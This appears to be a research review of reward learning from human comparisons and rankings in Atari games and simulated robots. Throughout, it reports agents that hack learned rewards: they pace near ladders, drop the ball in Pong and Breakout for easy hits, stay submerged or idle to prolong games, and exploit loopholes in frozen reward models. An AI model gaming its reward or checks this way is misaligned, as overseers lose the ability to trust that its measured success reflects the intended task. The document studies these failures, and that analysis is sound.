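Contractors judged the clips for two runs in each game, one with 6,800 labels and one with 3,400. Both runs used demonstrations but no automatic labels. The contractors' answers reached the reward model about every six hours, during which the agent played around 1.2 million steps. The simulated teacher answered after every 100,000 steps, so bad behaviour could go uncorrected for about 12 times as many steps when people judged the clips.

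In most games, human and simulated judgments led to similar scores. Human judgments did better only in Beamrider, and clearly worse in Montezuma's Revenge, Pong and Breakout. To find out why, Ibarz and colleagues plotted the learned reward against the game score. In those last three games, the reward learned from people did not follow the score. The plots make the simulated judgments look somewhat better than they were, because the reward models trained on them also had automatic labels and came from the best of three runs. A mismatch can also be harmless. In Q\*bert, where the player changes the colour of tiles, the reward learned from people did not distinguish covering one tile from covering two in a short clip, but it tracked the score well over 1,000 steps.

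### Montezuma's Revenge

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores rooms full of traps, collects keys and treasure, and loses no points for dying. The simulated teacher applied a small penalty at the end of a whole game, but the contractors penalized every death. Ibarz and colleagues report that the agent trained on the contractors' feedback became passive.

The contractors may have been following instructions. Christiano and colleagues had told their own contractors to choose the clip "in which better things happen", to ignore how the agent got into its situation, and to treat any clip that shows a death as "definitely bad". That guide did not cover Montezuma's Revenge, and Ibarz and colleagues say only that they also told contractors to judge the outcome visible in the clip. If they kept the rule about deaths as well, the contractors correctly applied a rule that was wrong for this game.

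Suppose the agent stands on a ledge in one clip and jumps to its death in the other. Neither clip contains points, so the simulated teacher calls a tie unless the death ends the game. A person prefers the first clip. If people do so in 95 of 100 such pairs, the Bradley-Terry model fits a reward gap of ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94 between standing and dying. If they also prefer a clip with a key to a clip with nothing 95 times out of 100, that gap is 2.94 as well, even if the annotators think that a key is worth ten deaths. Ibarz and colleagues note more generally that a reward of 10 against 11 produces the same label as 10 against 100.

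So let the key be worth 1 and a death −1, and let p be the chance that the agent gets the key before it dies. Then:

value of trying = p · 1 − (1 − p) · 1 = 2p − 1

An agent that succeeds one time in five averages −0.6 per attempt, so it does better by standing still, which earns 0. Under the game's own score, the same attempt is worth 0.2 of a key on average, and trying is never worse than standing still.

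Discounting makes this worse, because deaths tend to come sooner than keys. If a death comes 10 steps into an attempt and the key is 100 steps away, a discount of 1% per step reduces the weight of the death to 0.90 and the weight of the key to 0.37.

| Chance of getting the key | Value of trying, game score | Value of trying, learned reward | Value of trying, learned reward with discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
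| 20% | 0.2 | −0.6 | −0.65 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0 | −0.27 |
| 70% | 0.7 | 0.4 | −0.02 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.24 |

With discounting, the agent has to succeed about 71% of the time before trying beats standing still. An agent that stands still gets no practice, so its success rate stays at 20%. Its clips also become useless for correcting the reward, because comparing two clips in which the agent does nothing gives another tie.

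Demonstrations raise the agent's chance of success at the start, but it still needs to practise wherever its imitation is imperfect. The death penalty was probably not the only cause of the poor result, because Ibarz and colleagues attribute part of it to random labelling mistakes.

### Pong and Breakout

In Pong and Breakout, the annotators prioritized hitting the ball over scoring points. Ibarz and colleagues found that this sometimes made it worthwhile for the agent to drop the ball and get an easy hit when play restarted.

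The clips make this preference easy to understand. Most rallies last longer than a 1.7-second clip, so a clip often shows a hit but no point. The simulated teacher would call two clips without points a tie, but a person who sees the paddle hit the ball in one of them has a reason to prefer it. In the earlier instructions for Breakout, Christiano and colleagues encouraged this preference by putting paddle hits first, ahead of breaking blocks. Their Pong instructions mentioned only getting the ball past the opponent and keeping it from getting past the agent's own paddle.

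Suppose the learned reward in Pong is 1 for a hit and −0.3 for a miss. An agent that returns the serve and misses the next ball earns 0.7 but loses the point. Because a miss subtracts only 0.3 and brings a new serve, the agent can earn more reward by letting the ball go when the rally has become difficult and a new serve offers an easier run of hits.

The agent could not have learned this from the tester, who lost at Pong but was trying to return the ball. The comparisons changed the agent's goal, and imitation was too weak to prevent that.

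The Pong agent improved substantially with more human labels, which would be surprising if the annotators had consistently taught it the wrong goal. The extra labels may have covered more clips in which a player scored. There was only one run for each number of labels, so the improvement could also be luck.

### Reward pits

Ibarz and colleagues had reason to expect people to do better than the simulated teacher in games that require a lot of exploring. A person can see that the agent is heading toward a ladder and encourage it long before it earns any points. Rewarding intermediate steps like this is called reward shaping. The labels show that the annotators did prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. But these preferences produced what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive, unproductive behaviour.

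The reward model scores four consecutive frames and does not take the agent's action as input. When an annotator prefers a clip in which the agent walks toward a ladder, training raises the reward for the screens in that clip, including those near the ladder. The annotator meant to encourage movement toward the ladder, but the agent now receives a reward for every step it spends near the ladder.

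Suppose the area around the ladder scores 0.05 per step and everything else scores 0, except for a key worth 1 that lies 100 steps beyond the ladder. Staying near the ladder forever is worth 5, while climbing on to the key is worth 0.37. The four frames show some movement, so the model might learn to reward only steps toward the ladder. The agent could then pace back and forth and collect the reward on every other step, which is worth about 2.5. Pacing would yield no net reward only if the penalty for each step away matched the reward for each step toward the ladder. Annotators judging one pair of clips at a time have no reason to make the two match.

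An annotator can stop favouring the ladder once the agent gets stuck there, but two features of the training probably slowed the correction. The reward model's training drew equally on all labels, old and new, whereas Christiano and colleagues had trained theirs on only the latest 3,000 so that new labels carried enough weight. New labels also arrived more slowly over time, at roughly half the initial rate after 5 million steps and a tenth after 45 million.

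### Beamrider and other cases where shaping helped

Human labels beat simulated ones in Beamrider, a space shooter, and Ibarz and colleagues think this was probably because the annotators implicitly shaped the reward. Christiano and colleagues had told annotators for this game that shooting enemy ships was good and getting shot was very bad. A simulated teacher calls two clips a tie if neither scores points, even if the agent loses a life in one of them without ending the game. A person can choose the less dangerous clip, so the reward model also learns about danger.

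The annotators may thus have penalised deaths in both Beamrider and Montezuma's Revenge, with opposite results. In Beamrider, a ship can shoot several enemies before anything hits it, so even a heavily penalised death does not make it better to stop playing. A ship that survives longer also has more time to score. This explanation is plausible but untested, and the results it explains come from a single run per setting in a game with noisy scores.

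Shaping had also worked in the 2017 study. In Enduro, an agent that explored at random rarely managed to pass other cars, and it learned little from simulated comparisons. Human judges tended to reward any progress toward passing a car, and an agent trained on their comparisons outperformed one trained on the true score with the same algorithm. In Ant, a simulated task with a four-legged robot, Christiano and colleagues asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and human labels significantly outperformed simulated ones.

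In these cases, the agent could not easily collect the extra reward without making progress on the task. A car that keeps gaining on the one in front eventually passes it. A robot can stay upright by standing still, but when both robots were upright, the instructions for Ant favoured the one moving faster to the right. In the ladder example above, the agent can collect the extra reward without making progress, as it can when it is rewarded for hitting a ball regardless of where the ball goes.

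### Do people judge the clip or teach the agent?

Ibarz and colleagues cite earlier work as arguing that humans are bad at shaping reward. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) reported the narrower finding that people's feedback on an action depends on how the learner has been behaving.

Online workers were asked to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile as quickly as possible without stepping on green ones. The dog actually followed a script. In its first two attempts, depending on the group, it walked over the green tiles, took a detour around them, or took the shortest permitted path. In the third attempt, every dog took the detour. Workers rated each step from −50 to 50. On average, they rated the first step of the detour positively only when it improved on the dog's earlier behavior. The average rating was 9.8 if the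 dog had walked over green tiles before, −18.3 if it had already been taking the detour, and −10.8 if it had been taking the shortest path.

MacGlashan and colleagues model such feedback with the advantage function:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q is the value of an action, as in DQfD, and V is the value of what the learner currently tends to do in that situation. Suppose three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10. The middle action gets feedback of 5 if the learner always picks the worst one, but −5 once it always picks the best. A trainer who gives feedback this way can reward a clumsy attempt early on and discourage it later, as animal trainers do.

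MacGlashan and colleagues therefore regard this feedback as useful and blame algorithms that treat it as a fixed reward. They cite earlier studies in which that mistake led to "positive reward cycles", where the learner repeats a loop because it keeps collecting praise. Reward pits look like the same problem. They demonstrated a related failure on a small wheeled robot that had learned to stay near a ball after many quick rewards. When it then received a single reward for staying, it moved away, because the older algorithm, TAMER, had lowered its estimate of the value of staying after the smaller reward. Their own algorithm, COACH, treats feedback as a correction to current behaviour, so any praise strengthens the behaviour it follows. With COACH, the robot learned five behaviours in less than two minutes each, although the trainer was one of the researchers. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop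 Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) later proved that a variant of COACH also converges under advantage feedback.

Comparisons should depend less on the learner's current standard than the ratings of single actions used in the dog experiment do. If two clips begin in the same situation, V is the same for both and cancels out when a person compares them, but Atari clips usually begin in different situations. A person may then prefer a clip in which the agent recovers from a bad position to one in which it plays unremarkably in a good position.

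Newer experiments support the idea that people look beyond the rewards inside a clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, compare a car speeding toward a brick wall with a car that escapes a crash with a scrape. The speeding car has not hit anything yet, so its clip has the higher total reward. They expect most people to prefer the escape, and propose that people judge by regret, meaning how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best possible ones. For tasks without chance events:

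regret = value at the start − (reward in the clip + value at the end)

If the speeding car starts from a position worth 10 and ends in one worth −90, with no reward on the way, its regret is 10 − (0 − 90) = 100. If the other car starts at 9, loses 1 for the scrape and ends at 10, its regret is 9 − (−1 + 10) = 0. In a grid-world driving task, regret predicted people's choices better than total reward did, and rewards fitted on the assumption that people choose by regret led to better policies. But the Atari systems fitted human judgments as if people had added up the rewards in each clip, and *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) points out that many other systems do the same.

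This suggests another possible explanation for the reward pits. An annotator may prefer the clip with the ladder because it ends in a more promising position, rather than because they want to steer the agent. In either case, the learner mistakenly credits the steps in the clip with value that comes after the clip ends.

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught ten people to compare clips by total reward and another ten to compare them by regret, with ten more in a control group. Both kinds of training significantly shifted people's answers in the intended direction. But rewards learned from the group trained on total reward performed comparatively poorly, so getting people to answer as the algorithm assumes does not guarantee a better reward. Training in regret also failed to carry over to a new task, which Hatgis-Kessell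 and colleagues suspect was due to fatigue. Changing only the wording of the question had weaker and less consistent effects.

Stronger evidence of deliberate steering comes from outside robotics and games like Atari. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) had people play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the split. They told some participants that their answers would train an AI to make proposals. Across five experiments (each with about 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*), these people changed their choices to teach the AI to make fair offers, even when they could not benefit from the training. Many kept making these choices in a later session, after learning that their answers would no longer train anything.

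Later experiments suggest that people do such steering with little calculation. In Treiman, Ho and Kool's *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025), participants training an AI to respond to offers rejected unfair ones, even though they could have earned more by accepting them. Playing for money differs from judging clips, and neither study involved an agent that learned while people watched. Still, a contractor judging clips of Montezuma's Revenge could have acted the same way, marking down each death because dying looks bad, without working out that the agent would stop moving.

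## When did Atari agents learn behaviour that neither source supported?

In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine that shoots enemies, picks up divers and has to surface before its air runs out. The tester averaged about 74,000 points. An agent trained on the tester's demonstrations, automatic labels and 6,800 comparisons averaged about 500, and Ibarz and colleagues report that it never learned to surface. Neither source had taught it to stay underwater, since the tester surfaced for air and the simulated teacher judged clips by the game's points. In three other games, agents earned more and more learned reward while their scores collapsed, although the same error-free teacher had labelled the clips.

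### Why the submarine stayed down

Ibarz and colleagues mainly blame their decision to remove the boundaries between games. Reinforcement learning normally treats the end of a game as the end of all reward, so an agent that dies loses everything it would have earned afterwards. Their agent received no such signal, and each lost game ran straight into the next. Instead, the simulated teacher counted a small penalty when a game ended, and the agent had to learn about that penalty from the comparisons. The agent gained more from the extra time for shooting enemies than it lost from the penalty.

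Suppose shooting earns 0.02 per step and the submarine has 40 steps of air left, just enough to surface. The agent can surface, which takes 40 steps without reward and then allows steady shooting, or it can stay down and shoot for 40 more steps before drowning. Rewards lose 1% of their weight per step, and the penalty for a lost game is 0.5.

| | Value of surfacing | Value of staying down |
|---|---|---|
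| Reward stops when the game ends | 1.34 | 0.66 |
| A new game follows, minus the penalty | 1.34 | 1.67 |

With ordinary episode boundaries, surfacing is worth twice as much as drowning. Without them, drowning is worth more unless it carries a penalty of about 1 or more. A more accurate reward model would not have been enough to fix this, because the agent was maximising reward over time while the researchers graded it on points per game.

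The penalty was also hard to learn. If a game lasts 1,000 steps, only about one in 40 random clips shows its end.

The demonstrations included more than an hour of Seaquest, and they helped when the reward was better. Agents trained on the true score reached 12,400 points with them and 1,860 without. In the learned-reward runs, the imitation loss should have favoured surfacing on screens the tester had seen. But an agent that plays much worse than the tester soon reaches screens the tester never saw, where the learned reward has more influence.

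### What a comparison leaves out

Ibarz and colleagues add that the comparisons did not capture how much larger the game's reward is for bringing all the divers to the surface than for shooting enemies. A comparison gets the same label whether the two rewards are 10 and 11 or 10 and 100.

Suppose an enemy is worth 20 points, a full load of divers is worth 1,000, and a 1.7-second clip has room for at most three enemies. The teacher will always prefer a clip with a rescue to one without. These preferences are consistent with a rescue being worth 1,000 points, but also with it being worth only 61. If going to the surface means missing ten enemies, or 200 points, the agent should go if a rescue is worth 1,000 points but not if it is worth 61.

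The simulated teacher always picks the clip with more points, so its choices don't show how large the difference is. A judge who made mistakes according to the Bradley-Terry model would often confuse a 10-point clip with an 11-point clip but almost never with a 100-point clip, so the error rates would show the sizes of the gaps.

According to Ibarz and colleagues, the reward model can learn how far apart two clips' rewards are only if it happens to be trained on pairs of clips that link them through intermediate rewards. Suppose the model fits every clear preference with a gap of 3 between predicted rewards. If it is trained on comparisons of clips worth 10 and 40, 40 and 70, and 70 and 100, it will place 10 and 100 a total of 9 apart. If it is trained only on the direct comparison, it will place them 3 apart, the same as 10 and 11. The learned gap therefore depends on which clips the program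 happened to draw.

### Training on a frozen reward model

To test the learned rewards, Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward model from the best run in each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch for 50 million steps. Having a fully trained reward model from the start should have made learning easier, but the new agent did not score significantly higher in any game than agents whose reward model was trained alongside them. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The learned reward rose during training while the game score fell sharply, because the agent had found loopholes in the reward model.

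Ibarz and colleagues trace the loopholes to the timing of the reward. The learned reward matched the score less closely over 25 steps than over 1,000, and an agent can exploit a reward that arrives at slightly the wrong moment. Suppose a 25-step clip that should total 1 ends with the agent picking up a key. The reward model can assign the whole 1 to the last step or 0.04 to each step, and both fit the label equally well. In the second case, an agent that stops just short of the key earns 0.04 per step, or 40 over 1,000 steps, without scoring any points in the game. If it takes the key, it earns one more 0.04 and the reward ends.

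When the agent approaches the key without reaching it, the teacher rates the clip equal to one in which nothing happens, so such clips would correct the timing. But there may be few of them near any one key, since keys and treasure are rare in these games. This failure resembles the reward pits that human judges created, except that here the teacher made no mistakes.

How well the reward model fit the labels did not predict whether it would fail. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, its loss stayed fairly close to the lowest possible value. In Enduro the loss was more than four times the minimum, yet the frozen model caused no collapse. Enduro awards points continuously, so the teacher often prefers one of two nearly identical clips because it earned a single extra point. The model missed those small differences but learned to recognise crashes, which matter far more.

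An annotator who keeps labelling the agent's clips during training can mark a loophole as bad once it appears in them. Ibarz and colleagues saw persistent reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen, and concluded that fresh feedback is effective at preventing it in Atari games.

Their own runs with human judges weaken that conclusion. The contractors kept labelling throughout training, but agents still learned to drop the ball in Pong and Breakout to get an easy hit on the restart. That result also fits the description of reward hacking. The frozen test also made two changes at once, fixing the reward and replacing the old agent with a new one.

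### Does fresh feedback prevent reward hacking?

Experiments with simulated robots confirm that a fixed reward is risky. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) studied robots that plan by searching. At every step, the planner generates 256 variations on what an imitation policy would do, scores them with a fixed reward model, and carries out the first action of their weighted average. Harder search puts more weight on the plans with the highest scores. In a task where a robot arm had to open a drawer, the imitation policy succeeded in all 10 runs. With a reward model trained on one person's 300 comparisons, hard search failed in all 20 runs, and the true return fell by 76%. With the true reward, the same search beat the imitation policy.

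That reward model predicted 97% of held-out labels correctly, but the arm pulled about 10 cm short of the handle, a failure similar to the key example. The person had been unable to decide 55 of the 300 pairs, and the planner apparently needed those pairs to open the drawer. When Bakshi and Bose ranked all 300 by true return, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs, but it never did with the decided pairs alone.

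Bakshi and Bose prove a limit on what any such search can promise:

true gain ≥ learned gain − σ · s

Here σ is the spread of the reward model's errors across the candidate plans, and s measures how far the planner moves from weighting all plans equally. With 256 plans, s is 0 for equal weights and about 16 if the planner picks the best-scoring plan. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 256 is about 2.8 standard deviations above the average, so picking it is certain to help only if σ is less than about 18% of the scores' standard deviation. Held-out accuracy does not measure σ. Another drawer model was right on 88% of held-out pairs, but its scores for the planner's candidates had a correlation of only 0.07 with the candidates' true value.

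Reward hacking can also occur while the true score rises. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot policy to open the middle drawer of several, using a frozen reward model that scores camera images. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of attempts that opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's success signal raised success by 13.9 points and left wrong-drawer attempts nearly unchanged. On a physical robot, the policies trained on the learned reward opened the wrong drawer in 24% of trials, up from 8% before that training.

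Luo and colleagues explain this with a rule for gentle optimisation. An outcome becomes more common if its average learned reward is higher than the average across all the policy's current attempts. Before training, the learned reward averaged 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer attempts and 0.32 for all attempts. Most attempts achieved little and scored low, so training replaced them with both successes and wrong-drawer attempts. In Atari, Ibarz and colleagues looked for a falling score, a test that would have missed this kind of failure.

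Fresh labels help. When Bakshi and Bose used half of their 500 labels on the planner's own behaviour, the average return under hard search rose from 504 to 834, but the planner still failed in 2 of 10 runs. It succeeded in all 10 when it also used five reward models and subtracted their disagreement from the score. Similarly, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found in simulations with language models that over-optimisation diminished over repeated rounds of feedback and retraining.

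*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) provides the strongest evidence against relying on fresh labels. In one task, an agent should water every tomato plant in a small grid, and only the first visit to each plant counts. An agent that learned its reward from scratch received 361 new comparisons per round. After about 1,800 comparisons, the reward model had been trained on many pairs in which visiting more plants was better, and it rewarded every step on a plant. The agent then stayed at one plant. Later labels improved its performance, but further updates made it worse again.

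This hacking recurred but was not permanent, so it does not strictly contradict the finding in Atari. However, someone without access to the true score can't tell whether training has stopped at a good moment or a bad one.

Freezing the reward doesn't always cause a collapse, either. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also developed a method that corrects a human-written reward using comparisons between the agent and a reference policy. New agents trained on the corrected, frozen rewards did nearly as well as possible in simulated traffic control, pandemic policy and insulin dosing. Longer training improved the results in the pandemic task but eventually worsened them in the insulin task. A frozen reward may therefore be safe only for about as much training as the agent had while people were still correcting it.

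An earlier study, *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023), helps separate the effect of freezing the reward from the effect of starting a new agent. The researchers trained a simulated running robot while learning its reward, then trained new robots on the frozen reward. With the same number of comparisons, more practice between rounds of labelling made the original robot run better but the new robots run worse. McKinney and colleagues suspect that clips of a skilled runner contain too little information about how to get from bad running to good running.

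McKinney and colleagues found a failure closer to the Atari loopholes in a gridworld with two rooms. The original agents mostly stayed in the room that earned reward, so the labels provided little information about the other room, and a single reward network sometimes gave high rewards there by accident. Some new agents did much better than the originals, but nearly as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When the researchers averaged five networks, every new agent did at least as well as the original. Ibarz and colleagues had used single networks. But averaging works only if the networks make different mistakes. Hard search still failed in 9 of 10 runs of the drawer task with human labels, even though Bakshi and Bose subtracted the disagreement among five networks from their average score.

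More precise labels would not remove the problem entirely. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) trained reward models on the exact true reward in gridworlds and Atari games. In one gridworld, the model closely matched the true reward on its training data but differed significantly from it in a changed version of the environment.

### Unstable training

Even with fresh labels, Ibarz and colleagues sometimes saw the game score drop for a while as the learned reward rose, especially when the labels contained errors. Their contractors mislabelled 5% to 10% of pairs. When the researchers added errors at that rate to the simulated teacher's answers, scores fell little in most games but considerably in Montezuma's Revenge.

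The labelling schedule may have prolonged these drops. By the end of training, only about five new pairs arrived per 100,000 steps. If a fifth of the agent's clips show a loophole, five pairs will include about two such clips. The reward model then has to learn about the loophole from those two clips, mixed in with thousands of older labels.

Several attempts to improve the method made training less stable. Ibarz and colleagues let the agent and the reward model share weights, because both had to learn to interpret the screen. This destabilised training, as did copying weights from the agent to the reward model. They do not say why, but with shared weights, every update to the agent also changes the reward it is trained to maximise. They also tried algorithms that predict the whole distribution of future reward instead of its average, hoping to make the agent less sensitive to the scale of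 the reward, but could not get training to stabilise.

The most abrupt failure came when the score patches in the demonstrations accidentally differed from those in the agent's own frames, and performance dropped to zero. A person would hardly notice the difference, but a network can use any consistent difference to tell the two sets of images apart. It may then learn to copy the tester only on images that never appear when it plays. Ibarz and colleagues tried to make the agent more robust by adding noise and stronger regularisation, which discourages a network from relying on small details, but every attempt lowered its performance.

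## What went wrong when people ranked the demonstrations themselves?

Researchers can ask a person to rank the demonstrations once, before the agent starts to practise, instead of collecting demonstrations and comparisons separately. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced one such method, T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward EXtrapolation). Its agents outscored their best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games. Later tests found serious errors in rewards learned this way. In the submarine game Seaquest, one such reward was about 44 times as high for an agent that did nothing as for one that played.

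### From a ranking to a reward

Suppose a person carries the mug to the desk in 30, 20 and 12 seconds and ranks the fastest attempt best. An imitator would aim for one of those times, but the order suggests that 8 seconds would be better still. T-REX tries to learn a reward that continues such a trend beyond the best demonstration:

1. Someone ranks the demonstrations from worst to best. Twelve demonstrations give 66 pairs.
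2. A program picks two demonstrations at random and cuts a clip of the same length from each, 50 to 100 observations long in most Atari games. It does this 6,000 times.
3. A neural network learns to score screens so that the clip from the better demonstration gets the higher total. It uses the Bradley-Terry model.
4. An agent trains on this reward for 50 million frames. The reward model stays frozen.

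Nobody watches the clips, so some labels are wrong. To limit these errors, Brown, Goo and colleagues required the clip from the better demonstration to start at least as late in the game as the other clip, and found that this improved the results. They think the rule helps partly because it encourages rewards that grow as the game progresses. In Enduro, agents trained on short clips scored nothing, so the researchers compared whole games with most of the frames removed.

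### Eight Atari games

In the main experiments, the demonstrations came from partly trained agents, and the game score, rather than human judgment, determined their ranking. In a separate test, online crowd workers compared pairs of the same demonstrations. Six judgments decided each pair, and the researchers dropped pairs without a clear majority.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, ranked by score | Pairs the crowd ranked correctly | T-REX, ranked by the crowd |
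|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 63% | 3,457 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 88% | 253 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 59% | 0.03 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 78% | 2.5 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 80% | −13 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 76% | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 80% | 655 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 85% | 1,005 |

Each T-REX score is the average of 30 games for the best of three training runs, which flatters the method. Even so, weak demonstrations held these agents back less than they held back the agents in the 2018 Atari study. T-REX agents outscored that study's combined agent in Breakout, Q\*bert and Seaquest, although on average its demonstrations had been 38 times better. T-REX has no imitation loss to tie the agent to the demonstrator. (The two studies also used different learning algorithms.)

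With the crowd's rankings, agents beat the best demonstration in only five games. Brown, Goo and colleagues blame noisy labels for the collapse in Enduro, where the crowd's rankings were little better than chance. But the crowd was almost as unreliable in Beam Rider, and the agent there did as well as with perfect rankings, so the harm from wrong rankings seems to depend on the game. In a simulated hopping task, T-REX tolerated errors in up to about 15% of pairs.

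Two of the seven successes with perfect rankings are weak evidence that the learned reward was good. In Pong, the reward favoured long games without a clear winner, and the agent still lost by two points on average. In Q\*bert, the reward tracked the game score poorly. The agent scored 40 times as much as the best demonstration because it had found a repeatable way to make an enemy jump off the edge of the board. Neither the demonstrations nor the ranking supported this behaviour, which happened to earn points.

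T-REX did worst in games with mazes and several competing goals. Besides Hero, it failed with demonstrations from human novices in Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent scored 0 against a novice's 2,600, and in Ms. Pac-Man, where it scored 551 against 1,360. *SPLASH!* (2025), which extends ranking methods to long tasks, still lists Montezuma's Revenge and Hero as games where T-REX struggles to learn a good reward. T-REX also fell far short of the better set of demonstrations for a simulated four-legged robot. Its agent covered a distance of 7, while the best demonstration covered 55 and an agent trained on the true reward covered 182.

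### An agent that does nothing

*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) examines how far such rewards can be trusted. Its method, Bayesian REX, keeps many possible rewards instead of one. It describes each screen by 64 learned features and treats the reward as a weighted sum of them. It then samples many sets of weights, favouring those that agree with the ranking of the 12 demonstrations. Each set gives a predicted total reward for any policy. The method uses the average as its prediction and the 5th percentile as a cautious estimate, since 95% of the sampled rewards predict more.

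The researchers noticed that longer games tended to have higher scores. If the learned reward were slightly positive at every step, a policy could receive a high total just by lasting a long time. They tested this with an agent that never acted. The table compares that agent with the most trained of four agents that had learned from the true score.

| Game | Predicted reward, playing | Predicted reward, doing nothing | Cautious estimate, playing | Cautious estimate, doing nothing | Steps, playing | Steps, doing nothing |
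|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 57.6 | 102.5 | 31.5 | −1,557.1 | 2,965 | 99,994 |
| Seaquest | 55.8 | 2,471.6 | 25.3 | 842.5 | 2,265 | 99,994 |
| Breakout | 13.9 | 41.2 | 6.2 | 1.0 | 1,021 | 7,000 |
| Enduro | 526.2 | 245.9 | 192.9 | −31.7 | 3,888 | 3,322 |
| Space Invaders | 150.5 | 18.8 | 63.8 | 3.8 | 848 | 504 |

The inactive agent scored zero in all five games. Its predicted reward was too high in the three games where doing nothing makes the game last longer, and low in the other two. In Beam Rider, playing earned about 19 times as much predicted reward per step as doing nothing, but the inactive agent lasted 34 times as long, so its total was higher. In Seaquest, both earned about 0.025 per step, so the learned reward measured little more than how long the game lasted.

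The cautious estimate exposed the inactive agent in Beam Rider but missed it completely in Seaquest. In Breakout it overrated doing nothing, putting it slightly above the weakest of the four players, and underrated the agent with by far the best score of any tested, giving it −370 when it had scored 401 points. That agent had broken bricks in the upper layers, which no demonstration had reached, so some of the sampled rewards scored this as good and others as bad. A check that penalises unfamiliar behaviour will penalise real improvements as well as reward hacking, which is a problem for T-REX because its purpose is to find improvements.

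The researchers had built the inactive agent as a test, and the agents trained on Bayesian REX rewards beat the best demonstration in all five games. Discounting probably helped. If rewards lose 1% of their weight per step, a reward 500 steps away counts for less than 1% of its value, so an agent gains little by prolonging a game to 99,994 steps and benefits more from earning more per step. In Seaquest, where playing earned no more per step than doing nothing, the trained agents scored at most 735, not far above the best demonstration's 600.

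An earlier version of Bayesian REX produced a Beam Rider agent that survived without playing. It alternated between pressing left and right, which kept its ship between two enemy firing lanes. Over 2,000 steps it scored about 2 points, while an agent trained on the true score earned 2,135. The final version of Bayesian REX rated this trick below proper play, but it rated its own agent, which scored 649, at nearly twice the value of the agent that scored 2,135. All three runs were the same length, so length was not the only source of error.

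One of the researchers also played Space Invaders badly on purpose in several ways. A run spent hiding behind a barrier scored no points but had a predicted reward of 83, while a run that shot aliens in only two of the columns scored 315 points and had a predicted reward of 56. When the researchers cut every run to its first 600 steps, the predicted reward for the hiding run fell just below that for the shooting run.

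### Surviving instead of making progress

A small example shows how a correct ranking can lead to such a reward. In an imaginary game, a runner collects coins while avoiding enemies, and better players both live longer and collect more. The learner assumes that

total reward = a · steps + b · coins

Three ranked demonstrations have one coin for every 100 steps. The table gives totals for these demonstrations and for two runs the learner has not seen, under three possible rewards.

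| Run | Steps | Coins | Coins only (a = 0, b = 1) | Both (a = 0.005, b = 0.5) | Survival only (a = 0.01, b = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst demonstration | 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Middle demonstration | 200 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Best demonstration | 400 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Skilled player | 1,000 | 20 | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| Hiding in a corner | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 100 |

All three rewards fit the ranking equally well, and more demonstrations with one coin per 100 steps would not distinguish them. But hiding earns more reward than skilled play if surviving for 450 steps is worth more than a coin. Even under the reward that gives half its weight to coins, hiding is more than three times as valuable as skilled play.

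Cutting the demonstrations into clips of equal length doesn't solve the problem, because adding the same amount to every step's reward then leaves the predicted preference unchanged. The labels therefore don't determine whether a step of mere survival should earn a positive or a negative reward. In T-REX, Brown, Goo and colleagues squeezed the network's output into the range from 0 to 1 before giving it to the agent, so every extra step of survival earned a positive reward.

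Without that squeezing, the sign can be reversed. Brown, Coleman and colleagues also tested a group of five T-REX networks, which rated the inactive agent last in all five games. But in Seaquest, the networks also rated the three better players below the weakest one, whose games were half as long. They seem to have penalised long games in general, including the inactive agent's, rather than poor play.

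Other imitation methods have the same problem. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tests for reward learning, includes a task with three states. The agent can move back and forth between two of them until time runs out, or enter the third and end the episode. An algorithm that makes every reward positive will keep the agent moving, and one that makes every reward negative will lead it to end the episode, whatever the demonstrations contain. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) found both biases in practice. When rewards were always positive, agents kept going until time ran out in every environment and never learned the task. Negative rewards worked where finishing the task was the only way to end an episode, but elsewhere agents ended episodes early without succeeding.

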